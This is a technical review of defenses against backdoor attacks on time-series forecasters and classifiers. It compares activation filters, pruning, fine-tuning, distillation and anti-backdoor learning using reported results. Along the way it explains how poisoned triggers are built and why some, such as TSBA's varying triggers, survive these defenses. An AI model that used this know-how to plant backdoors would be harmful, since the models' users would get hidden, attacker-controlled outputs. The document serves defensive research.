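Both methods might do better than Neural Cleanse against TSBA-B, because they don't need one pattern that works on every series. They only need the network to represent the different triggers similarly. ElectricDevices would be a good dataset for a first test, since it has about 1,275 training samples per class. Neither method helps against TSBA-A if the attacker delivers only the finished model.

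### Clusters in place of classes

Nguyen and colleagues used the k-means groups mentioned earlier as pseudo-labels for forecasting windows. To form the groups, they flattened each window's activations in the second-to-last layer into one long vector and clustered these vectors. Their version of spectral signatures, called Spectral, then scores and removes windows within each group.

They used the number of groups that performed best. If "best" means most effective against the attack, a real defender couldn't choose the number this way, because measuring the attack error requires the trigger.

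Whether Spectral finds the poison on PEMS03 depends on how k-means distributes it among the groups. Group size is not the problem, because even with 20 groups, the largest number tested, the average group has 785 windows. About 3% of all windows, or 470, contain the complete trigger and target. If k-means spreads these evenly, each group is 3% poison and Spectral has a good chance of finding it. If k-means puts them all in one group of 785, they make up 60% of that group. The genuine windows in it then score 2.25 times as high as the poisoned ones, so Spectral deletes the genuine ones first.

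Even a perfect ranking could leave enough poisoned windows for the backdoor to work. If the attacker inserts triggers at random steps, about 19% of the windows contain the whole trigger in their input and at least part of the target in their answer. By default, spectral signatures removes 15% of a class. If a filter removed 15% of the windows, all from this group, the model would still learn some of the backdoor from about one in twenty of the remaining windows. That may be enough, since *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% attack success rate on code models with only 1% of the samples poisoned.

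Nguyen and colleagues left out activation clustering, one of the label-searching methods, so the claim that it fails on forecasters rests on argument rather than measurement. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the pseudo-labels they made for Spectral could also have been used for activation clustering. The method would probably have struggled anyway, because a group of traffic windows can split naturally into weekdays and weekends, and the defender has no genuine classes to show how large a normal split is.

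### TED and TED++

Spectral signatures and activation clustering use a single layer, while TED, which Mo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, follows a sample through several layers. At each chosen layer, TED sorts the other samples by their distance from the tested sample and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class.

For a genuine 7, the nearest neighbor is likely to be another 7 from early on, so its ranks might be 4, 2, 1, 1, 1. A 3 with a trigger starts among other 3s and only later moves toward the 7s, so its ranks might be 300, 180, 40, 2, 1. TED uses principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation, to flag rank sequences that don't fit the usual ones.

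In 2025, Le, Zhang and colleagues extended the method to create TED++. For each class, TED++ models the surface on which genuine activations lie and a narrow tube around it. If a sample's activation falls outside the tube at some layer, TED++ gives the sample the worst possible rank at that layer, even if it has a close neighbor from the right class.

Nguyen and colleagues replaced the predicted classes with k-means groups, as they did for Spectral. This may remove the signal that TED uses. A backdoored image has to move from one class to another as it passes through the network, but a triggered traffic window can stay among windows from the same time of day at every layer, especially since most of its channels are clean.

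Nguyen and colleagues used TED to filter training data, but Gao, Peng and colleagues list it among the methods that check live inputs. TED could therefore do better as a live detector than Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest, although it would still need a substitute for classes.

### Results on forecasters

Averaged over the three forecasters, the FDER scores are:

| Dataset | Method | Random | Manhattan | FreqBack-TSF | BackTime |
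|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | Spectral | 0.502 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.539 |
| PEMS03 | TED | 0.528 | 0.467 | 0.473 | 0.495 |
| PEMS03 | TED++ | 0.499 | 0.479 | 0.473 | 0.513 |
| Weather | Spectral | 0.628 | 0.528 | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| Weather | TED | 0.618 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.539 |
| Weather | TED++ | 0.644 | 0.466 | 0.585 | 0.498 |
| ETTm1 | Spectral | 0.505 | 0.494 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| ETTm1 | TED | 0.527 | 0.479 | 0.526 | 0.529 |
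| ETTm1 | TED++ | 0.516 | 0.477 | 0.536 | 0.524 |

Each method averages about 0.52, so none has much effect. Of the 108 results for individual forecasters, 68 are between 0.45 and 0.55 and only 12 are above 0.6.

TED++ gets the best score, 0.845, when it defends FEDformer against the Random attack on the Weather dataset. It raises the attack error from 13.4 to 45.2 and the clean error by only 1.4%. On the same model and dataset, TED++ scores 0.753 against FreqBack-TSF. But it has no meaningful effect against BackTime (0.507), and it scores 0.405 against Manhattan because it makes clean forecasts 24% worse.

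Changing the forecaster also removes most of the benefit. With the Random attack on the Weather dataset, TED++ scores only 0.514 on SimpleTM. It scores 0.573 on TimesNet, but this is close to a false win because the clean error rises by 85% as the attack error rises from 12.7 to 32.2.

Eight of the 12 scores above 0.6 are for the Random attack. This fits the theory behind these methods, because Random's triggers are identical and should leave similar traces in the activations. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failures to channel dilution, which is a plausible cause but can't be the only one, because Random poisons the same share of channels as the other attacks.

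### Scores without a defense

Small differences between FDER and 0.5 may not be caused by the defenses. In a separate experiment on shifted traffic data, Nguyen and colleagues included an unshifted control, which is effectively a second undefended run of BackTime on PEMS03. Scoring this run as if it were a defense shows roughly how much FDER varies between runs.

| Forecaster | Clean error, first run | Clean error, second run | Attack error, first run | Attack error, second run | FDER of second run |
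|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 16.093 | 16.688 | 10.760 | 13.577 | 0.586 |
| SimpleTM | 17.268 | 16.519 | 9.131 | 8.218 | 0.500 |
| TimesNet | 19.459 | 22.041 | 22.713 | 21.293 | 0.441 |

A model with no defense can score from 0.44 to 0.59. The runs may differ by chance or in their settings, but either way a score in this range is weak evidence about whether a defense works.

Spectral, TED and TED++ probably did no harm to TimesNet in this case. Their scores, between 0.442 and 0.445, suggest damage, but their clean errors, from 21.9 to 22.0, are almost the same as in the second undefended run. The first undefended run probably produced an unusually good forecaster.

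The comparison also suggests that the 26% increase in FEDformer's attack error, one of the better results for the pruning method IMS, was there before IMS changed anything. For all three forecasters, the errors after IMS are within 0.2% of those in the second undefended run.

TED++'s 0.845 is far outside this range, so run-to-run variation of this size can't explain it. A few repeated runs would show how reliable that result is.

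### Comparing activations across forecasters

None of these methods compares activations across models, so differences in layers and scales between architectures don't matter. But a defender can rely on a method that worked on another model only if poisoned samples stand out in a similar way in both models' activations.

An image classifier's last layer only has to choose a class, so training tends to give samples with the same label similar activations in the layer before it. A forecasting model's last layer has to produce the level and shape of every channel, and large differences between ordinary windows can dominate the model's activations. According to Nguyen and colleagues, researchers know little about what these activations represent.

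The results under Random, where the methods do best, show how much depends on the architecture:

| Method | Forecaster | Layers used | PEMS03 | Weather | ETTm1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED | FEDformer | 5 | 0.505 | 0.658 | 0.500 |
| TED | SimpleTM | 20 | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.633 |
| TED | TimesNet | 5 | 0.452 | 0.536 | 0.448 |
| TED++ | FEDformer | 5 | 0.561 | 0.845 | 0.512 |
| TED++ | SimpleTM | 20 | 0.496 | 0.514 | 0.596 |
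| TED++ | TimesNet | 5 | 0.440 | 0.573 | 0.440 |

TED is fairly consistent on SimpleTM, with scores above 0.6 on all three datasets. This could be due to the architecture or to the number of layers. TED used 20 layers on SimpleTM, but memory limits forced Nguyen and colleagues to use only five on the other two models. Using more layers doesn't guarantee better detection, since TED++ used the same 20 layers and did worse.

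Flattening the activations may also have thrown away useful information. SimpleTM represents each channel separately, so a defender could cluster and score the windows one channel at a time and avoid mixing clean channels with poisoned ones. FEDformer and TimesNet combine the channels in their first layer, so this would not work for them.

A defender could train one separate network to represent the data and use it with any forecaster, instead of relying on the victim model's activations. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in their defense, replacing its usual distances on the raw data with distances between embeddings from TS2Vec, a general-purpose network for time series. On the Weather dataset under the BackTime attack, the average FDER fell from 0.874 to 0.833, and training TS2Vec took about 22 hours. The score is still high, but other parts of the defense contribute to it, so it doesn't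 show that the embeddings could find the poison by themselves.

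## Pruning and fine-tuning a backdoored model

Someone who receives only a finished model can try to repair it by pruning the parts that carry the backdoor or by fine-tuning it on clean data until it no longer responds to the trigger. These repairs work noticeably better on forecasting models than input perturbation or activation filtering, though the benefit varies widely between models.

### How fine-pruning works

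Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, assumes that a backdoor uses units that stay idle on clean inputs. A unit is one internal component of the network, such as a single filter in a convolutional layer. The defender needs some trusted clean data and takes three steps:

1. Run the clean samples through the model and compute each unit's average activation, usually in a late layer.
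2. Remove units one after another, starting with the least active, until performance on clean data drops by more than a chosen amount.
3. Fine-tune what remains, which means training it a little further on the clean samples.

Suppose the last layer has four units, and the model's output is a weighted sum of their activations.

| Unit | Average activation, clean inputs | Average activation, triggered inputs | Output weight |
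|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| D | 0.01 | 2.00 | 3 |

Unit D carries the backdoor. The trigger raises its activation by 1.99, which moves the output by about 6. Fine-pruning removes D first, and clean outputs change by only 0.03.

Fine-tuning without pruning would hardly affect D. In each training step, an output weight changes in proportion to the prediction error times the unit's activation. With an error of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, A's weight changes by 0.09 per step and D's by 0.001. Even after 100 steps in the same direction, D's weight would only fall from 3 to 2.9.

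If the backdoor instead works through A and B, pruning keeps those units because they are the most active. Fine-tuning can then change their weights, but the clean data provides no training signal for removing the response to the trigger. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken the backdoor only as a side effect of adjusting weights that the backdoor shares with the real task.

The ranking also assumes that activations can't be negative, so a unit whose average is near zero is idle. Many forecasting models have units whose activations can be positive or negative. A unit that swings between −1 and +1 averages zero even though the model uses it constantly, so a defender should average absolute values instead.

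### Two relatives of fine-pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues introduced neural attention distillation (NAD) in 2021 as an extension of fine-tuning. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data to serve as the teacher. The defender then fine-tunes the original model, the student, on the same data while training its internal responses to be closer to the teacher's.

NAD compares these responses through attention maps, which are unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer. For a layer with several channels of activations F over time, the map at step t is

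A(t) = F₁(t)² + F₂(t)² + … 

It shows where in the series the layer reacts strongly. The student minimizes

task loss + β · (distance between the student's and teacher's maps, each scaled to length 1)

with the distances summed over several layers. The weight β sets how closely the student has to follow the teacher. Since the teacher is itself only a fine-tuned model, it may still contain part of the backdoor.

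Adversarial neuron pruning (Wu and Wang, 2021) removes units according to their sensitivity rather than their activity. It searches for small changes to the units' weights that most damage predictions on clean inputs. In a backdoored classifier, such changes tend to push clean inputs into the attacker's class, which exposes the units responsible. This method could find a backdoor in units that are also active on clean inputs, where fine-pruning would miss it.

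### Fine-pruning on images and time series

In their 2024 comparison, Jiang and colleagues used the same network on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and three time-series datasets. These are the averages over all the attacks on each dataset:

| Dataset | ASR, no defense | ASR, fine-pruning | CA, no defense | CA, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 75.2% | 85.6% | 82.2% |
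| GTSRB | 99.3% | 94.6% | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| ArabicDigits | 92.4% | 42.4% | 75.0% | 61.8% |
| ECG5000 | 91.0% | 36.0% | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| UWave | 92.6% | 32.5% | 83.0% | 72.6% |

Fine-pruning seems to remove backdoors much better on time series than on images. It barely weakens them on GTSRB but cuts the attacks' success by more than half on all three time-series datasets. However, clean accuracy also falls on those datasets, by 10 points on UWave, 13 on ArabicDigits and 27 on ECG5000. The ECG5000 model then misclassifies more than a third of ordinary heartbeats, which is too many to consider it repaired.

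Jiang and colleagues describe pruning the model but not fine-tuning it afterward. If they did skip that step, they tested only the first half of the defense, and fine-tuning might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

### How much the stopping rule explains

Jiang and colleagues pruned each model until its clean accuracy fell below the lowest clean accuracy of any undefended model. If that minimum was set separately for each dataset, one inaccurate model lowers the stopping point for all the others. On ECG5000, the model attacked with TimeTrojan-DE has a clean accuracy of only 86.4%, so the model attacked with TSBA-B, at 98.1%, could lose 11.7 points before pruning stopped. On GTSRB, an image dataset, no attacked model could lose more than 1.4 points. The average allowed loss was 0.8 points on GTSRB and 2.7 on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.5 to 5.8 on the time-series datasets. The rule therefore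 allowed deeper pruning on time series, which could make fine-pruning look more effective there.

However, the allowance doesn't predict which backdoors fine-pruning removed. TimeTrojan-DE has the lowest undefended accuracy on all three time-series datasets, so its models had no allowance, yet its success rates fell from 96–98% to 28–43%. Models attacked with TSBA-B had the largest allowances, from 12 to 14 points, and the attack still succeeded 55% to 63% of the time.

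The reported accuracies don't fit the rule well either. After fine-pruning, the attacked models were close to the stopping point on CIFAR-10 but well below it on the other datasets, by an average of 23 points on ECG5000 and 10 on GTSRB. Within each dataset, the pruned models' accuracies under different attacks are within 3 points of each other (64.0%, 63.1% and 63.5% on ECG5000). This looks like the effect of a common limit, but a lower one than the paper describes. Jiang and colleagues also pruned the ECG5000 model without a backdoor, which kept an accuracy of 95.5%, well above both limits.

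Since the depth of pruning is uncertain, it makes more sense to compare datasets by how much clean accuracy fell after pruning. It fell by 10.4 points on both GTSRB and UWave, but the remaining ASR was 94.6% on GTSRB and 32.5% on UWave. If the drop in accuracy is a fair measure of depth, deeper pruning can't explain the whole difference.

The table is poor evidence that backdoors in time-series models are easier to prune, because all three time-series datasets fall between the two image datasets in points of ASR removed per point of accuracy lost. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning lowered ASR by 23.3 points and accuracy by 3.5 points, a ratio of 6.7. The ratio is 5.8 on UWave, 3.8 on ArabicDigits, 2.0 on ECG5000 and 0.5 on GTSRB, though it may change as pruning goes deeper.

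### TSBA resists both pruning and distillation

The choice of attack matters at least as much as the type of data. These are the success rates that remain on the time-series datasets:

| Attack | Defense | ArabicDigits | ECG5000 | UWave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeTrojan-FGSM | Fine-pruning | 21.1% | 20.0% | 14.5% |
| TimeTrojan-FGSM | NAD | 7.6% | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| TimeTrojan-DE | Fine-pruning | 42.8% | 29.4% | 28.4% |
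| TimeTrojan-DE | NAD | 26.8% | 18.2% | 11.3% |
| TSBA-B | Fine-pruning | 63.2% | 58.7% | 54.7% |
| TSBA-B | NAD | 57.6% | 45.2% | 48.5% |

NAD, by contrast, did worse on time series than on images. Given 5% of the clean data and ten epochs (passes through that data), it reduced the average ASR to about 17% on both image datasets but only to between 22% and 31% on the time-series datasets. TSBA-B accounts for this gap. Without it, NAD's average ASR on time series would be 13%, slightly lower than on images.

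NAD seems to have difficulty with varying triggers in images as well as time series. Like TSBA, the image attack Dynamic varies its trigger from sample to sample. On GTSRB, Dynamic still had an ASR of 69.6% after NAD, while no other attack kept more than 7.5%. The pattern is weaker on CIFAR-10, where two other attacks survived slightly better than Dynamic.

Jiang and colleagues had already concluded in 2022 that TSBA resists existing defenses, after tests that included fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning. The way they train the trigger generator may explain why. They first train the classifier on clean data. Then they train the generator to find small changes that push this classifier toward the target class, and keep updating the two in turn. The easiest changes to find are probably those that activate units the classifier already uses to recognize the target class. Fine-pruning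 would keep these units because they are active on clean inputs. TimeTrojan also optimizes its triggers, though, and fine-pruning weakened it much more, so this can't be the full explanation.

The drop in clean accuracy also suggests some overlap between the backdoor and the real task. On ECG5000, NAD lowered clean accuracy by only 2.7 points in the model without a backdoor but by 23.5 points in the model attacked with TSBA-B, using the same amount of clean data. The small clean set can't be the only cause, since it would hurt both models similarly. If the attacked model uses the same units to classify heartbeats and recognize triggers, weakening its response to triggers could easily make it worse at classifying heartbeats.

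A small clean set could still limit what NAD achieves. Five percent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, but five percent of the 352-recording version of UWave is about 18 recordings, or roughly two for each gesture.

### Repairing forecasters

Nguyen and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on forecasters, each with 5% of the training windows as trusted clean data. For fine-pruning, they removed 1% or 5% of the units per round until the clean error had risen by more than 1%, 10% or 20%, and then fine-tuned the model. Averaged over the three forecasters, the FDER scores are:

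| Dataset | Method | Random | Manhattan | FreqBack-TSF | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | Fine-tuning | 0.625 | 0.608 | 0.641 | 0.594 |
| PEMS03 | Fine-pruning | 0.633 | 0.624 | 0.647 | 0.623 |
| PEMS03 | NAD | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| Weather | Fine-tuning | 0.716 | 0.711 | 0.770 | 0.743 |
| Weather | Fine-pruning | 0.733 | 0.727 | 0.799 | 0.762 |
| Weather | NAD | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.720 |
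| ETTm1 | Fine-tuning | 0.664 | 0.676 | 0.658 | 0.623 |
| ETTm1 | Fine-pruning | 0.671 | 0.688 | 0.664 | 0.636 |
| ETTm1 | NAD | 0.607 | 0.624 | 0.613 | 0.579 |

All of these scores are above 0.5, and most are above 0.6. Of fine-pruning's 36 results for individual forecasters, 26 are above 0.6, compared with 12 of the 108 results for the three activation-based filters. The attacker's choice of target makes little difference. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and fine-pruning tests on PEMS03 with an upward trend and an up-and-down shape instead of the usual cone, fine-pruning's averages stayed between 0.593 and 0.648.

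Fine-pruning beats fine-tuning in all twelve rows and columns of the main comparison, but only by 0.006 to 0.029. Fine-pruning averages 0.684 and fine-tuning averages 0.669, so fine-tuning alone provides more than 90% of the improvement over 0.5. The remainder may not come from pruning, because Nguyen and colleagues tried six combinations of settings for fine-pruning and list only one for fine-tuning, and the best of six runs will usually beat a single run by a little.

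NAD averages 0.635, slightly worse than the simpler method it extends. This may be because the teacher is a fine-tuned forecaster that still responds to the trigger, and matching it closely limits the student's improvement. The 2024 study of classifiers did not test plain fine-tuning for comparison, so NAD's good results there may come more from the fine-tuning than from the attention maps.

### Large differences between forecasters

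The averages hide a large spread. These are the mean scores for each forecaster over all twelve combinations of dataset and attack:

| Method | FEDformer | SimpleTM | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.785 | 0.644 | 0.578 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.794 | 0.673 | 0.585 |
| NAD | 0.761 | 0.589 | 0.557 |

Against the BackTime attack on the Weather dataset, fine-pruning scores 0.931 on FEDformer, raising the attack error from 8.0 to 58.0 without changing the clean error. It scores only 0.593 on SimpleTM, because the attack error rises from 15.3 to 19.5 and the clean error increases by 3%. A defender who tested fine-pruning on FEDformer would greatly overestimate how well it protects SimpleTM.

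The ranking of the forecasters also changes between datasets. On ETTm1, fine-pruning works better on SimpleTM than on FEDformer under two of the four attacks, so SimpleTM isn't generally resistant to repair. One possible cause of the variation is that Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned every model with the same learning rate, 0.0001, which may change the weights of some networks too little to disrupt the backdoor. Testing several learning rates would help settle this.

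On TimesNet, all three methods score below 0.5 on PEMS03 under every attack, which suggests that they do more harm than good. As with the activation-based filters, much of this apparent harm probably comes from the undefended model used for comparison. Measured against the second undefended run under BackTime, fine-pruning's score rises from 0.460 to 0.547, so it probably does little harm or good. Its scores on the other two models stay well above 0.5 with the same change, going from 0.740 to 0.683 on FEDformer and from 0.670 to 0.681 on SimpleTM. Unlike most results of the activation-based filters, these scores are too high for a difference between two runs to explain.

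### How much clean data BadTime requires

In a BadTime attack, the attacker trains the model for the victim. Xiang and colleagues point out that the victim still has clean training data but wants to avoid the cost of training. They therefore tested repairs with 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of that data. The tests used TimesNet on three datasets, including ETTh1, an hourly counterpart of ETTm1.

Pruning removed the least active 90% of the channels in the model's last block. Fine-tuning trained the whole model for ten epochs, and fine-pruning combined the two. The score is the share of the backdoor that a defense removes:

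removal rate = (E_defended − E_backdoored) ÷ (E_clean − E_backdoored)

Each E is the distance between a model's forecast and the attacker's target, and E_clean belongs to a model that never had a backdoor. On ETTh1, the backdoored model misses the target by 0.336 and the clean model by 0.781, so a removal rate of 50% would mean an error of about 0.56. The results are averages over three runs:

| Dataset | Share of clean data | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
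|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 5% | 34.2% | 52.0% | 67.9% |
| ETTh1 | 10% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 75.4% |
| ETTh1 | 20% | 34.2% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| ETTh1 | 50% | 34.2% | 88.8% | 96.3% |
| ETTm1 | 5% | 28.4% | 18.0% | 53.5% |
| ETTm1 | 10% | 29.2% | 28.9% | 69.4% |
| ETTm1 | 20% | 28.4% | 57.1% | 81.0% |
| ETTm1 | 50% | 28.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Weather | 5% | 12.6% | 19.5% | 20.5% |
| Weather | 10% | 12.0% | 34.2% | 30.0% |
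| Weather | 20% | 12.0% | 65.5% | 47.9% |
| Weather | 50% | 12.0% | 94.5% | 62.0% |

With 5% of the data, the amount Nguyen and colleagues allowed, fine-tuning removes 30% of the backdoor on average and fine-pruning removes 47%. Removing nearly all of it requires half the data, and even that isn't enough for fine-pruning on the Weather dataset.

Pruning helps most when clean data is scarce. On ETTm1 with 5% of the data, it raises the removal rate from 18.0% to 53.5%. On Weather, it starts to hinder as the amount of data grows, and Xiang and colleagues don't explain why. The pruned model may have too few channels left to relearn the forecasts properly.

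The table may overstate how much data a defender needs. Ten epochs on half the training set involve ten times as many weight updates as ten epochs on 5% of it, so the higher removal rates could come from the extra training as well as the extra data. Running 100 epochs on the 5% set would separate the two, although the model could overfit. If that worked nearly as well, a defender would need much less clean data than the table suggests.

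The removal rate suggests that a model with an FDER of 0.740 can still have most of its backdoor. Lin and colleagues' clean FEDformer missed BackTime's target on PEMS03 by 39.86. If that figure also applies to Nguyen and colleagues' models, fine-pruning removes (21.445 − 10.760) ÷ (39.86 − 10.760), or 37%, of BackTime's backdoor, while fine-tuning and NAD each remove about 25%.

### Why pruning alone removes so little

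Xiang and colleagues attribute the weak results of pruning to how they build the trigger. They start with a piece of real data and, during training, keep it smooth and within the normal range of each input channel. They argue that such a trigger activates the same network channels as clean inputs, so pruning leaves them in place.

This is plausible, but they don't report measuring which channels respond to the trigger, and the test allows another explanation. They pruned only the last block of TimesNet. Each block adds its output to its input, so a signal from an earlier block can bypass the pruned channels. If the backdoor is in an earlier block, pruning the last one would fail no matter what the trigger looks like.

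The forecasting study offers a rough check. Manhattan's triggers are also pieces of real data, while Random's are noise. If realistic triggers rely on highly active units, pruning should add more to fine-tuning against Random than against Manhattan. It adds slightly less, 0.011 compared with 0.015 on average. Both gains are tiny, and these attacks aren't BadTime, so this doesn't refute the explanation. A better test would be to record every channel's activation with and without the trigger, then prune the channels that change most. If that removed the backdoor where ordinary pruning failed, it would support Xiang and colleagues' account.

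### When a repair is worth trying

Fine-tuning on 5% clean data is often enough to weaken a backdoor in a forecaster, so it is a sensible first step for anyone who has that much. How hard that data is to obtain depends on the attack. A company that sent its own clean data to an outside trainer can reuse it and pays only for computing time, but one whose data may be poisoned has to verify every reading it uses. Fine-pruning can require more clean data, because Nguyen and colleagues also used clean validation windows to rank the units and decide when to stop. If these windows come from the ordinary validation set, the defender is trusting another 20% of the record. A defender who has verified half of the training data could instead train a new model on that half and avoid the backdoor.

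It is harder to tell whether the repair worked. In the BadTime tests, every defense kept the clean error within 0.05 of the clean model's, whether it removed 12% of the backdoor or 98%. That margin isn't always small, since 0.05 is a fifth of TimesNet's normal error on Weather, but it doesn't show how much of the backdoor remains. A defender therefore can't use clean forecasts to choose a learning rate or pruning depth.

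One way around this is to plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model, repair the copy, and measure how much of the backdoor survives. This test reveals repair settings that are too weak for the architecture. But a good result doesn't guarantee that the repair will work on the real backdoor, which may be harder to remove than the planted one, just as TSBA-B is harder to remove than TimeTrojan. A defender who can't tolerate a partly working backdoor should therefore retrain from trusted data or use a defense that acts during training.

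## Separating poisoned samples by how fast they are learned

Some defenses try to keep the backdoor out of the model during training. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which Li, Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this by trying to identify samples that the model learns suspiciously fast. The loss on poisoned samples usually falls first because the model only has to link one trigger to one label, while the real task requires many features. ABL has worked well on sequence classifiers and badly on forecasters.

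### How ABL works

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to recordings of normal heartbeats and labels them abnormal. A classifier's usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to a sample's label. After a few epochs, p might be 0.99 for the poisoned recordings and 0.6 for the genuine ones. The losses are then 0.01 and 0.51, so sorting the samples from lowest to highest loss puts the poisoned ones first.

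The defender isolates the samples with the lowest loss and trains the model to minimize

(average loss on the other samples) − (average loss on the isolated samples)

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The minus sign in the second term pushes the model away from the labels of the isolated samples, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target. The defender doesn't have to find every poisoned sample, because weakening this link for some triggered samples also weakens it for others with similar triggers. In their 2024 comparison, Jiang and colleagues had ABL isolate only 1% of the samples, although the attacker had poisoned 10%.

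Unlearning can go too far, since −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Jiang and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, isolated samples, and then trained for another 60 epochs on all the data to recover accuracy. They then unlearned the isolated samples for 20 epochs at a learning rate of only 0.0001.

### How E2ABL traps the backdoor

E2ABL (end-to-end ABL) replaces these stages with a single training run. It adds a second output, or head, to the early layers of the network. In ResNet-34, this head branches off after the second of four blocks and has three layers of its own. A backdoor is a simple rule, so a shallow network should be able to learn it before it learns much of the real task.

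1. Train the second head on all the data for two epochs.
2. Score each sample by how sharply its loss in the second head has dropped.
3. Put the 20% with the sharpest drops in a suspect set and the rest in a clean set.
4. Train the main head on the clean set and the second head on the suspect set.
5. Take the most suspicious 1% of all samples. The label that the second head predicts most often for them is presumably the attacker's target. Relabel these samples with the class that the main head considers most likely apart from the target, and train the main head on them as well.
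6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 after every epoch, and remove the second head at the end.

The loss-drop score is

Σ (Lᵢ − Lᵢ₋₁) ÷ (i − 1)², summed from epoch 2 onward

where Lᵢ is the sample's loss in epoch i. A falling loss gives a negative score, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious. If a poisoned sample has losses of 2.0, 0.4 and 0.2 in the first three epochs, its score is −1.6 − 0.2/4 = −1.65. A genuine sample with losses of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 scores −0.5 − 0.4/4 = −0.60. The weights shrink quickly, so the first drop matters most.

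The suspect set is deliberately large, at 20% of the data. If 10% of the data is poisoned, at least half of the suspect set is genuine, but a poisoned sample can rank fairly low and still stay out of the main head's training. If the attacker poisons more than 20% of the data, some poisoned samples must end up in the clean set.

### Results on sequence classifiers

Both methods do much better than fine-pruning and NAD on the same nine cases, and neither needs trusted clean data:

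| Dataset | Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, ABL | ASR, E2ABL | CA, no defense | CA, ABL | CA, E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicDigits | TimeTrojan-FGSM | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 72.3% | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| ArabicDigits | TimeTrojan-DE | 96.1% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 69.1% | 81.8% | 82.9% |
| ArabicDigits | TSBA-B | 97.7% | 24.1% | 16.9% | 83.5% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| ECG5000 | TimeTrojan-FGSM | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.2% | 92.9% | 96.4% |
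| ECG5000 | TimeTrojan-DE | 98.2% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 86.4% | 92.6% | 96.0% |
| ECG5000 | TSBA-B | 98.7% | 10.8% | 8.6% | 98.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| UWave | TimeTrojan-FGSM | 87.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 81.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| UWave | TimeTrojan-DE | 96.6% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 78.1% | 86.6% | 91.2% |
| UWave | TSBA-B | 94.1% | 15.3% | 14.6% | 89.7% | 84.8% | 89.3% |

Against TimeTrojan, clean accuracy rose above that of the undefended model, probably because the mislabeled samples had also been interfering with the real task. Fine-pruning and NAD lowered clean accuracy in every case.

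TSBA-B is again the hardest attack to remove. On ArabicDigits, about one triggered recording in four still fools the model after ABL, and one in six after E2ABL, which is too many if the attacker can try repeatedly. ABL relies on strong attacks being learned quickly, but an attack's success rate doesn't predict how well these defenses remove it. For example, TimeTrojan-FGSM has the lowest success rate without a defense, and both methods remove it almost completely.

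The variation in TSBA's triggers is a more likely cause. Jiang and colleagues measured detection only on CIFAR-10, where E2ABL's suspect set contained all of the BadNets samples by the tenth epoch but only 94.4% of those from Dynamic, the image attack with varying triggers, leaving about 280 poisoned images in the clean set. TSBA isn't unusually resistant compared with image attacks, though. In E2ABL's worst result on images, an attack that builds its triggers from features of ordinary images still succeeded 25.6% of the time.

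Most of the protection comes from ABL's original idea. Averaged over the nine cases, ABL reduces the attack success rate to 6.7% and E2ABL to 5.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. E2ABL's advantage in clean accuracy is larger, at 2.9 points. When there is no attack, E2ABL stays within 0.2 points of ordinary training on all three datasets, while ABL loses 1.3 to 2.3 points.

### How much of E2ABL is specific to time series

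Jiang and colleagues say E2ABL is, to their knowledge, the first backdoor defense for time-series models. But the method doesn't use the order of the readings, and its network, score and thresholds are the same as for images. Jiang and colleagues also used only CIFAR-10, an image dataset, to study where to attach the second head, how large to make the suspect set and whether relabeling helps.

Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that E2ABL doesn't account for temporal structure, but the results suggest that a defense can work on sequence classifiers without doing so.

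The size of the dataset may be a bigger problem. In a training set of 352 recordings, like one version of UWave, the most suspicious 1% is only three or four recordings, so two easy-to-learn clean recordings could make E2ABL choose the wrong target label. The comparison also leaves out simple fixed patterns. The model may learn these too slowly for E2ABL to detect, although the resulting backdoor would also be less reliable.

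### Isolating samples by the strength of their response

A defender can keep ABL's unlearning step but find the suspicious samples in another way. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identifies them by how strongly the network responds. The paper is mainly about an attack on a trained classifier by someone who has none of its training data. The attacker alters samples from an unrelated dataset until the classifier assigns them to many different classes. The attacker then trains the classifier on these samples with and without a trigger, while keeping its outputs on the samples without the trigger close to the original outputs.

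In classifiers where the attack succeeded, Dong and colleagues found that triggered and clean samples produced clearly different response strengths, especially in the late layers. Their defense therefore isolates the 5% of samples with the strongest late-layer responses and trains the model for 20 epochs to minimize

(loss on the other samples) − α · (loss on the isolated samples)

This is ABL's objective with a weight α, which falls from 10 to 1 during training so that unlearning dominates at first. The results below are averages over three triggers and two networks, InceptionTime (convolutional) and LSTMFCN (partly recurrent):

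| Dataset | CA after attack | CA after defense | ASR after attack | ASR after defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 93.6% | 93.1% | 74.9% | 15.1% |
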